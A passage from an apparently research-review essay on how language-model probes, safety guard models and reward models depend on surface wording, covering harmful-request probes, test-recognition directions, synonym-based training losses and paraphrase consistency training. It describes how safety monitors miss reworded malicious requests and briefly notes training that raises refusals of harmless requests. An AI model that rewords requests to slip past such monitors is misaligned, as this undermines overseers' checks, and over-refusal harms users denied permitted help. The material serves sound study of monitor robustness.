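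If *M* is 1, Noël's results imply that *F* is about 47, *I* about 3.5 and *R* about 4.5. One framing and one set of items give a reliability of 1/56, or 0.018. Unlimited items would remove *I* and *R* but not *F*, so reliability would rise only to 1/48, or 0.021. Ten framings with one set of items would give 0.10. With Noël's four sets of items, unlimited framings would give about 0.54, and only more items could raise it further.

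These numbers come from four models of one family. In two other families, differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance (Qwen3) and 13.1% (OLMo-2). For OLMo-2, ten framings would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard. In all three families, the choice of framing changed the comparison between models more than the choice of items did.

Among the 400 scoring prompts, the tests are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words can separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also shuffled the labels in Manek's examples, which removes any information about which ones are tests. Directions built from the shuffled labels still reached 70 to 116% of Manek's published scores. The scores may therefore measure a prompt's format more than whether a model recognises a test, which could partly explain the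 models' tiny share of the variance.

### Probes for harmful requests

The same dependence on examples can make a safety monitor miss most malicious requests that come from outside its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary instructions, using one collection of each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but detected only 0 to 43% of the malicious requests in two other collections.

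To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make malicious requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the altered requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded them without the typical phrasing of an instruction, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a running Python program.

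Three of the models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was safe, answering correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. This looks like an unused grouping, since the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones but the probe relies on something else. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that answers a question about a request does more computation than one that has only read the request. The probe may therefore not have had access to all the information the model used to answer.

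All the harmless training requests came from one dataset and all the malicious ones from another, so any difference in style between the two datasets predicted the label. Classifiers that only counted words were also usually more than 95% accurate on these collections. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that probes rely on similar surface patterns. Their altered requests are better evidence of this, because two classifiers can both be nearly perfect on an easy test for different reasons.

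Part of the collapse on new collections may also come from the cutoff. Tsatsos set a cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful requests in the probes' training data. On a new collection it caught only 19 to 34%, although the AUROC there was between 0.67 and 0.84. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so their probes might also have kept some ability to rank new requests correctly.

Tsatsos trained these probes on 450 prompts that include near misses, with alarming words in both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The probes clearly learned more than a list of alarming words, since they reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt left out of training, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

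On the new collection, however, the text classifier scored 0.64, and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with at most 3% of everyday instructions. Training on near misses in one style evidently did not enable the probes to identify all harmless uses of alarming language.

### When the wording points the wrong way

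A probe that loses a lot of accuracy on misleading wording may still be using more than the words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect three things a request might require of an AI agent: outside information, calculation or other processing, and a change to something. They gave the requests to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and applied a separate probe for each requirement to the model's activations before it began to answer.

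The researchers then wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer to one of these questions. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live stock levels, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives accuracy (%) for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and for a classifier that counts words and pairs of words.

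| Property | Probe, ordinary requests | Probe, misleading requests | Word counts, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Needs processing | 97.3 | 67.1 | 44.3 |
| Asks for a change | 99.2 | 97.3 | 79.5 |
| All three right | 94.0 | 60.5 | 38.6 |

On the other three models, the probes got all three properties right for 58 to 62% of the misleading requests. Two stronger text classifiers did no better than word counts. For Llama, the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points on ordinary requests to about 22 on misleading ones. A probe that relied only on word counts would have become less accurate along with the word-count classifier.

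One property was hardly affected, perhaps because of how Choo and colleagues defined it. They used a request's literal verbs to decide whether it asks for a change, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user wants to book one. A concept defined by particular words leaves less room for misleading wording. The other two properties depend more on what the request means. Each property also had its own set of 70 to 77 misleading requests, so some sets may have been harder.

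Choo and colleagues' results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because of the training data. Half of Choo and colleagues' training requests came in sets of eight, one for each combination of properties within the same scenario, so a probe couldn't use the subject of those requests to guess the label. In Wang and colleagues' data, harmful and harmless requests differed in subject, style and source. The two teams also studied different concepts, so this explanation would need a direct test.

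Choo and colleagues' probes did much better than direct questions, the reverse of the result for harmfulness. When asked directly, their models named all three properties correctly for only 54 to 69% of ordinary requests. Harmfulness is a familiar idea that models have learned to discuss, whereas these properties belong to a classification the researchers devised. Neither a probe nor a direct question is always the better measure of what a model represents.

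*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a less favourable result for probes that detect whether a moral question is framed in terms of rules or consequences. Two word-count classifiers scored perfectly on the original questions but only 0.50 and 0.44 on rewritten ones. The activation probe scored 0.59 on the rewritten questions, better than either classifier but below the 0.75 scored by a hand-written keyword list. Beating a trained word-count classifier is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects more than wording if the rewritten texts still contain words that reveal the answer.

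The layer a probe is trained on can matter as much as its examples. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences worked well on both kinds of statement.

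An AUROC near 0 means that the early probes had found a strong signal other than truth. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result, because it would give a low score to "Paris is not in Australia", which is true. A wording gap in one layer therefore doesn't show that the whole model fails to connect the two wordings.

### Easy and hard concepts in PoolBench

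*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) mainly compares ways of *pooling*, or combining the activations of all the tokens in a passage into one list of numbers. It also compares 17 concepts on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which seems to offer a ranking of concepts by difficulty. For each concept, a probe was trained on about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it.

Averaged over models and pooling methods, AUROC was 0.94 or higher for bureaucratic style, code documentation, planning and signs of depression, but 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for contrast, hedging and legal formality. Agarwal concludes that the models' activations don't represent the hard concepts well at the chosen layer, so no pooling method could help much.

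But the passages without the concept (*negatives*) came from different sources. The table shows some examples, with the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B when the probe used the average activation over all tokens.

| Concept | Passages with the concept | Passages without it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic style | US bills | Restaurant and shop reviews | 1.00 |
| Academic tone | Abstracts of scientific papers | Reddit posts | 1.00 |
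| Deference | Polite messages | Neutral and impolite messages from the same collection | 0.89 |
| Positive sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.88 |
| Frustration | Reviews, Reddit posts and news | The same passages with the frustration softened or removed | 0.87 |
| Hedging | Abstracts, news and bills | The same passages in more assertive wording | 0.42 |
| Causation | Abstracts, news and bills | The same passages without explicit causal connectives | 0.41 |

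A probe trained to detect bureaucratic style can separate bills from restaurant reviews by subject, law versus food, without representing style. Subject is no help when the two examples are a passage about a drought and the same passage without the word "because". The five concepts Agarwal classes as hardest all had negatives made by rewriting the same passages. Most of the easiest had negatives from other sources, and concepts whose negatives were different passages from the same source tended to fall in between.

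The pattern has exceptions. Frustration had rewritten negatives and still scored 0.87, perhaps because softening a complaint changes more of the text than deleting a connective. Planning was the easiest concept on average, although its negatives came from the same three websites as its positives. However, Agarwal had excluded passages with planning keywords from those negatives, which left another surface cue. The source of the negatives therefore can't explain every difference, but it makes it unfair to compare causation directly with bureaucratic style.

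### Why the hardest concepts scored below chance

A missing representation doesn't explain why some scores were below chance. With 700 passages in each group, a probe performing at chance would rarely have an AUROC below 0.47, but several concepts were at about 0.4, so something must have made their probes systematically wrong.

The likely cause is how Agarwal tested the probes. Agarwal used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the passages into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Agarwal doesn't mention keeping a passage and its rewritten version in the same part. If the split was random, about 80% of test passages had their other version in the training data, with the opposite label.

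Suppose the training set includes a passage about a drought that contains "because" and is labelled as an example of causation. With about 1,100 training passages and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the probe can fit the labels by memorising each passage's topic. The test set includes the rewritten passage, which is also about the drought. Its activation is nearly the same, so the probe wrongly gives it a high score for causation. If this happens for many pairs, AUROC falls below 0.5.

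If memorisation explains the poor generalisation, a more flexible probe should memorise more and do even worse. Agarwal tested a small neural network, which scored lower than the linear probe on all five of the hardest concepts. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a flexible probe can also overfit for other reasons.

The length of the passages may also have made the test harder. Most contained 300 to 500 tokens, so removing a few connectives barely changes the average activation, even if the model represents causation clearly at the word "because". Length can't be the whole explanation, because probes that used only the last token did no better on causation, with an AUROC of 0.42 on Llama.

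Agarwal's data therefore don't show that causation is harder for these models to represent than bureaucratic style. Keeping both versions of each passage in the same part would show whether the scores below 0.5 disappear. Ranking the concepts fairly would also require both kinds of negatives for each one. For example, Reddit posts could serve as negatives for causation, and casually rewritten abstracts as negatives for academic tone. If causation then scored near 1 and academic tone fell sharply, the choice of negatives would explain much of the original difference.

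In Braun and colleagues' experiment, the chats with and without a disclosure contained the same picture requests, so negative examples from different sources can't explain why some disclosures were harder than others. For the probes, though, how hard a concept appears depends on both the wordings that express it and the wordings the probe has to tell apart from them.

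## What happens when training ties synonyms together

If scattered synonyms cause the wording gap, training that draws them together should close it, even for wordings left out of that training. If the gap arises because the model relies on a word such as "pregnant", training it to respond the same way to different wordings should help. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse on the trained wordings or stops using the text at all.

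### Several right answers for the next word

Ordinary next-token training has only one correct word at each position. If the text is "This sticker can be placed here", any probability the model gives to "attached" or "put" counts as an error. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) replaced the single correct word with a set of acceptable ones.

They did this for nouns, verbs and adjectives that form a single token, about 24% of all tokens. For each one, they took the model's own 100 most likely next words and filtered them in one of two ways. The first kept up to ten words whose activations in that context were close to the original word's. The second asked an instruction-tuned version of the same model to pick the synonyms. The loss for the resulting set is

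concept loss = −log(*p*(placed) + *p*(positioned) + *p*(attached) + *p*(put))

Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. The ordinary loss counts only "placed" and is −log 0.10, or 2.30. The concept loss counts all four and is −log 0.40, or 0.92. Training combines the two:

total loss = (1 − *λ*) × ordinary loss + *λ* × concept loss

The concept weight *λ* runs from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1, which uses only the set. All other words keep the ordinary loss.

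The concept loss depends only on the total probability of a set of synonyms, so it removes the pressure that ordinary training puts on them to differ. It also doesn't force them together, because a model can satisfy it by putting all the probability on one word.

Zhang and colleagues trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 short texts. They then averaged each model's final activations over each sentence and measured how similar the averages were for pairs of sentences. Finally, they correlated these similarities with human similarity ratings. The table gives the correlations for the first filtering method, multiplied by 100. Each figure is an average over the nine models, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the same models after a further round of training, described below.

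| Training | Correlation with human ratings | After contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 49.4 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 50.2 | 79.8 |
| Synonym sets, *λ* = 1 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| Random sets, *λ* = 0.25 | 47.2 | 79.8 |
| Random sets, *λ* = 1 | 40.3 | 79.9 |

Training with synonym sets beat ordinary training in all nine models, but only by 1.6 points on average. The benefit grew with *λ*. The synonym training also left perplexity over all tokens about 1 to 2 points worse than ordinary training did, which made it about the same as in the untouched models. Perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives alone improved.

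### Meaning or variety

The gain could come from the synonyms' meaning or just from exposure to more words. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues replaced each synonym set with the same number of random words. They suggest that a little of this noise may help as regularisation, but even at *λ* = 0.25 the random sets did worse than ordinary training in every model, so the choice of words in a set clearly matters.

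Random sets don't isolate the effect of variety, though, because they train the model to treat unrelated words as interchangeable. Data augmentation is a better control. The researchers made four extra copies of each text, replaced the content words with members of their synonym sets, and used ordinary training. These models were trained on the same synonyms but agreed less well with human ratings than the models trained with the concept loss. This may be partly because augmentation could change every content word at once and make the text unnatural, whereas the concept loss leaves the context intact.

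A third control gave content words extra weight in ordinary training. It predicted those words better than the concept loss did but matched human ratings less well, so extra weight on content words can't explain the concept loss's gain.

The method seems to strengthen connections the model already had. The synonyms came from the model itself or its instruction-tuned version. Applying the concept loss to one word per text, or using a quarter of the texts, worked about as well as the full training, and it would be hard to learn many new synonyms from so little training.

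The last column of the table supports this more strongly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every version on 50,000 sets of three sentences, moving one sentence in each set closer to the one that follows from it and away from the one that contradicts it. This *contrastive fine-tuning* raised the average to about 80 regardless of the earlier training. One Qwen model, which had fallen to 18.9 after training on random sets, recovered to 79.9. Its activations had evidently kept most of the information about meaning, although the simple similarity measure no longer detected it. Fine-tuning can therefore overcome a large synonym spread in a pretrained model, at least with 50,000 examples.

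The concept loss had swapped single words, while the test compared whole sentences, so these test sentences were of a new kind. The experiment shows that training can reduce scatter, but it did not test whether this closes a wording gap, because no model had learned to react to a trigger.

### Adding broader words

In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the idea with Llama-3-8B. They expanded nouns with synonyms or broader category words, taken from a dictionary or a language model. For "cake", the broader words include "dessert" and "baked goods". The listed synonyms include "pie" and "cookie", though neither means "cake" in ordinary English.

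Their loss also ties the words together more tightly, because it averages the words' log probabilities instead of adding their probabilities and then taking the logarithm. If "cake" has a probability of 0.60, "pie" 0.05 and "cookie" 0.01, the loss used by Zhang and colleagues is 0.42, but the averaged loss is 2.70. For a given total probability, the averaged loss is lowest when all three words are equally likely, so it pushes the model to treat "cake" and "cookie" as interchangeable even where the context clearly favours one.

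Iyer and colleagues also tried data augmentation, with one training example for each acceptable noun. This objective is nearly the same as the special loss, since both add up the logarithms of the nouns' probabilities. Augmentation did at least as well as the special loss, and augmentation with broader words gave the lowest perplexity on all their test sets.

Iyer and colleagues report that concept-trained models consistently did better than ordinary ones after further fine-tuning on seven classification benchmarks. However, they compare the best of 32 concept-trained versions with the best of 8 ordinary ones. Even if concept training had no effect, the best of the 40 would be concept-trained 80% of the time. On hate speech, an ordinary version matched the best concept-trained one at 90.5%. One method's score on a general language benchmark also ranged from 34% to 84% depending on the training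 texts. The benchmarks didn't hold out wordings of a trained concept, so this experiment provides little evidence about the cause of the gap.

### Safety classifiers that score paraphrases alike

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which score a chatbot's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to score answers consistently across wordings.

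They had a language model paraphrase each answer and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The guard model then scored the whole set, and training moved every score towards a common target:

loss = average of |score of paraphrase − target|

This requires no human labels, but the choice of target matters. The target is the 25th percentile of the scores if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and about the 40th otherwise. These percentiles are meant to follow the main group of scores, with a slight preference for caution.

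An answer counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label from the original, with 0.5 as the cutoff. Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate of flipped answers separately for those that the model rated as clearly unsafe, ambiguous or clearly safe. Averaged over the three groups and six guard models, the flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by 1 to 3 points for five models and barely changed for the sixth.

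The same language model wrote both the training paraphrases and these test paraphrases, so the test wording was new only in detail. A second test used answers rewritten in four styles that did not appear in training: Shakespearean English, legalese, overly dramatic speech and pirate talk. The table gives the flip rates, averaged over the six models.

| Original answer's score | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
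|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsafe (0 to 0.25) | 47.9 | 23.5 |
| Ambiguous | 84.6 | 69.9 |
| Clearly safe (0.75 to 1) | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| Average of the three | 50.2 | 36.6 |

The overall rate fell by 27% in relative terms for the new styles, compared with 59% for ordinary paraphrases, so about half of the improvement carried over. Three of the six models flipped more often than before on clearly safe answers.

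Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the size of these improvements. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes scores less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it can't change any label. Yet the flip rate for ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers fell from 50% to 3%, which is only possible if different answers now counted as ambiguous. Consistency training changes the scores too, so some of its effect on the flip rates may also come from answers changing groups. Comparing the same answers before and after training would remove this problem.

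The gain in accuracy can't come from regrouping. The adapters had a rank of 1, the smallest possible, in the larger models and 2 in the smaller ones. Such a limited change seems more likely to alter how a classifier uses its existing representations than to teach it many new synonyms. This fits better with a classifier that already groups synonyms but doesn't use the grouping than with one that lacks the grouping.

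### Paraphrases with and without a consistency penalty

Developers can simply add paraphrases to the training set with the same label, or they can also penalise the model for treating them differently. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared the two for reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. Their loss was

(score − correct score)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

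They then tested whether each model still preferred the better of two answers after 28 kinds of alteration, including typos, extra punctuation and renamed variables in code. Most of these kinds were new. The table gives accuracy (%) on three of the four test sets.

| Test set | Training | Original text | Altered text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| Chat | Paraphrases added | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 |
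| Chat | Consistency penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Hard chat | Paraphrases added | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 |
| Hard chat | Consistency penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| Safety | Paraphrases added | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 |
| Safety | Consistency penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

The penalty always left the smallest gap between accuracy on the original text and accuracy on the altered text, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original. On hard chat, that drop accounts for more than half of the reduction in the gap. On safety, the gap shrank even though accuracy on altered text also fell, from 75.3% to 73.1%. The gap is therefore a poor training target unless developers also track accuracy on both the original and altered text.

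Wu and colleagues trained the models only on paraphrases. On hard chat, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the accuracy lost to other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The models therefore seem to have become less sensitive to form in general instead of learning particular synonyms.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. After the model had learned ten tasks from one fixed instruction each, paraphrasing the instructions cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. The researchers then trained it further on the same demonstrations with 210 phrasings of the instructions, and gave a control model the same amount of extra training with only the original instructions. The table shows the change in success, in percentage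 points, when a paraphrase replaced the original instruction.

| Instructions in the test | Before extra training | Control | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases used in training | −38.0 | −32.0 | +2.0 |
| Withheld polite or wordy phrasings | −28.0 | −26.4 | +2.0 |

The control rules out extra training as the explanation. Most of the withheld phrasings differed only in detail from those used in training, since they put polite frames and filler words around a request, and the original model also handled them better. Typos and unusual capitals were a new kind of change. The loss from instructions with these changes fell from 28.8 to 6.8 points, a large improvement but the weakest of the five types tested. Adding an explicit consistency penalty made no measurable difference.

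This experiment also gives some evidence that distance from the training wording is a cause. For the original OpenVLA, paraphrases closer to the training instruction did less harm, with a correlation of 0.47 when a separate model measured similarity. The correlation was weak in a second robot model and absent in a third. Once training included varied phrasings, even structural rewrites lowered OpenVLA's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 48.0 before. Distance seems to have mattered mainly because training had used one instruction per task.

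Two other projects report similar results for factual questions. According to *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning made a model's answers to paraphrased questions about as consistent as those of much larger models. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on deliberately difficult paraphrases produced gains that carried over to other datasets and to paraphrases written by other models. The gains came mainly from fewer failures on particular wordings rather than from new knowledge, as we would expect if the model had already learned the answers but didn't always produce them.

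### When a model becomes too consistent

A model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Pinneri and Louizos's models came close to this when the training target was the plain average of the paraphrases' scores. This target often gave the lowest flip rates, but by pushing scores upwards. Some models no longer rated any answer as clearly unsafe, and accuracy fell by about 1 point.

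Models can also become consistent across rewordings by ignoring other information, such as an image. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested medical models on reworded questions about chest X-rays. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma changed its answer on 9.4% of questions, compared with 18.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version. But it also gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model. Some of the larger model's consistency probably came from guessing from the question alone.

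*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a reward for agreement to the usual reward for correct answers, since answers can agree and still be wrong. Li and colleagues tested for the problem directly by giving the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene. Success at the original task stayed below 3% after paraphrase training, so the robot was still following the instruction it was given.

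A concept that becomes too broad can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. Matching the model's outputs gave better protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but matching its activations was the only method that left refusals of harmless requests almost unchanged.

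The most direct danger of tying synonyms together is merging expressions whose difference matters. The paraphrase filter in *Guarding the Meaning* had a precision of only 64% on a standard test at its basic setting, although stricter settings did better. It accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", but the paraphrase still allows authorised visitors. A guard model scored the original at 0.21 and the paraphrase at 0.90 before training. Training changed the scores to 0.12 and 0.44, reducing a difference that was at least partly justified. The robot experiment had a similar problem, as one of the researchers judged that 32% of the test paraphrases changed the task.

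An edited model can ignore even the word "not". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examined methods that change a single fact in a model, such as changing Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. The edited models confidently answered "English" to both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". These methods don't train on synonyms, but the result shows how a change can carry over to new wording because the model ignores a word that reverses the meaning.

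A test for such failures has to use the kind of change used in training. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, showed this with networks that find the set of links with the lowest total weight connecting all the points in a graph. They trained the networks to ignore added pieces that couldn't affect the answer. When an added piece did change the answer, the networks' response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66.0 and 79.0%. When the researchers changed the answer by altering a number inside the original graph, the rate stayed near 99.5%. A test that only altered numbers in the original graph would have missed the damage.

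The same could happen with words, although these networks didn't process language. If training teaches a model to treat "pregnant" and "expecting" alike, its concept of pregnancy may become too broad. Testing the model on a near miss such as "I am expecting a parcel" could reveal this, while neutral small talk probably would not.
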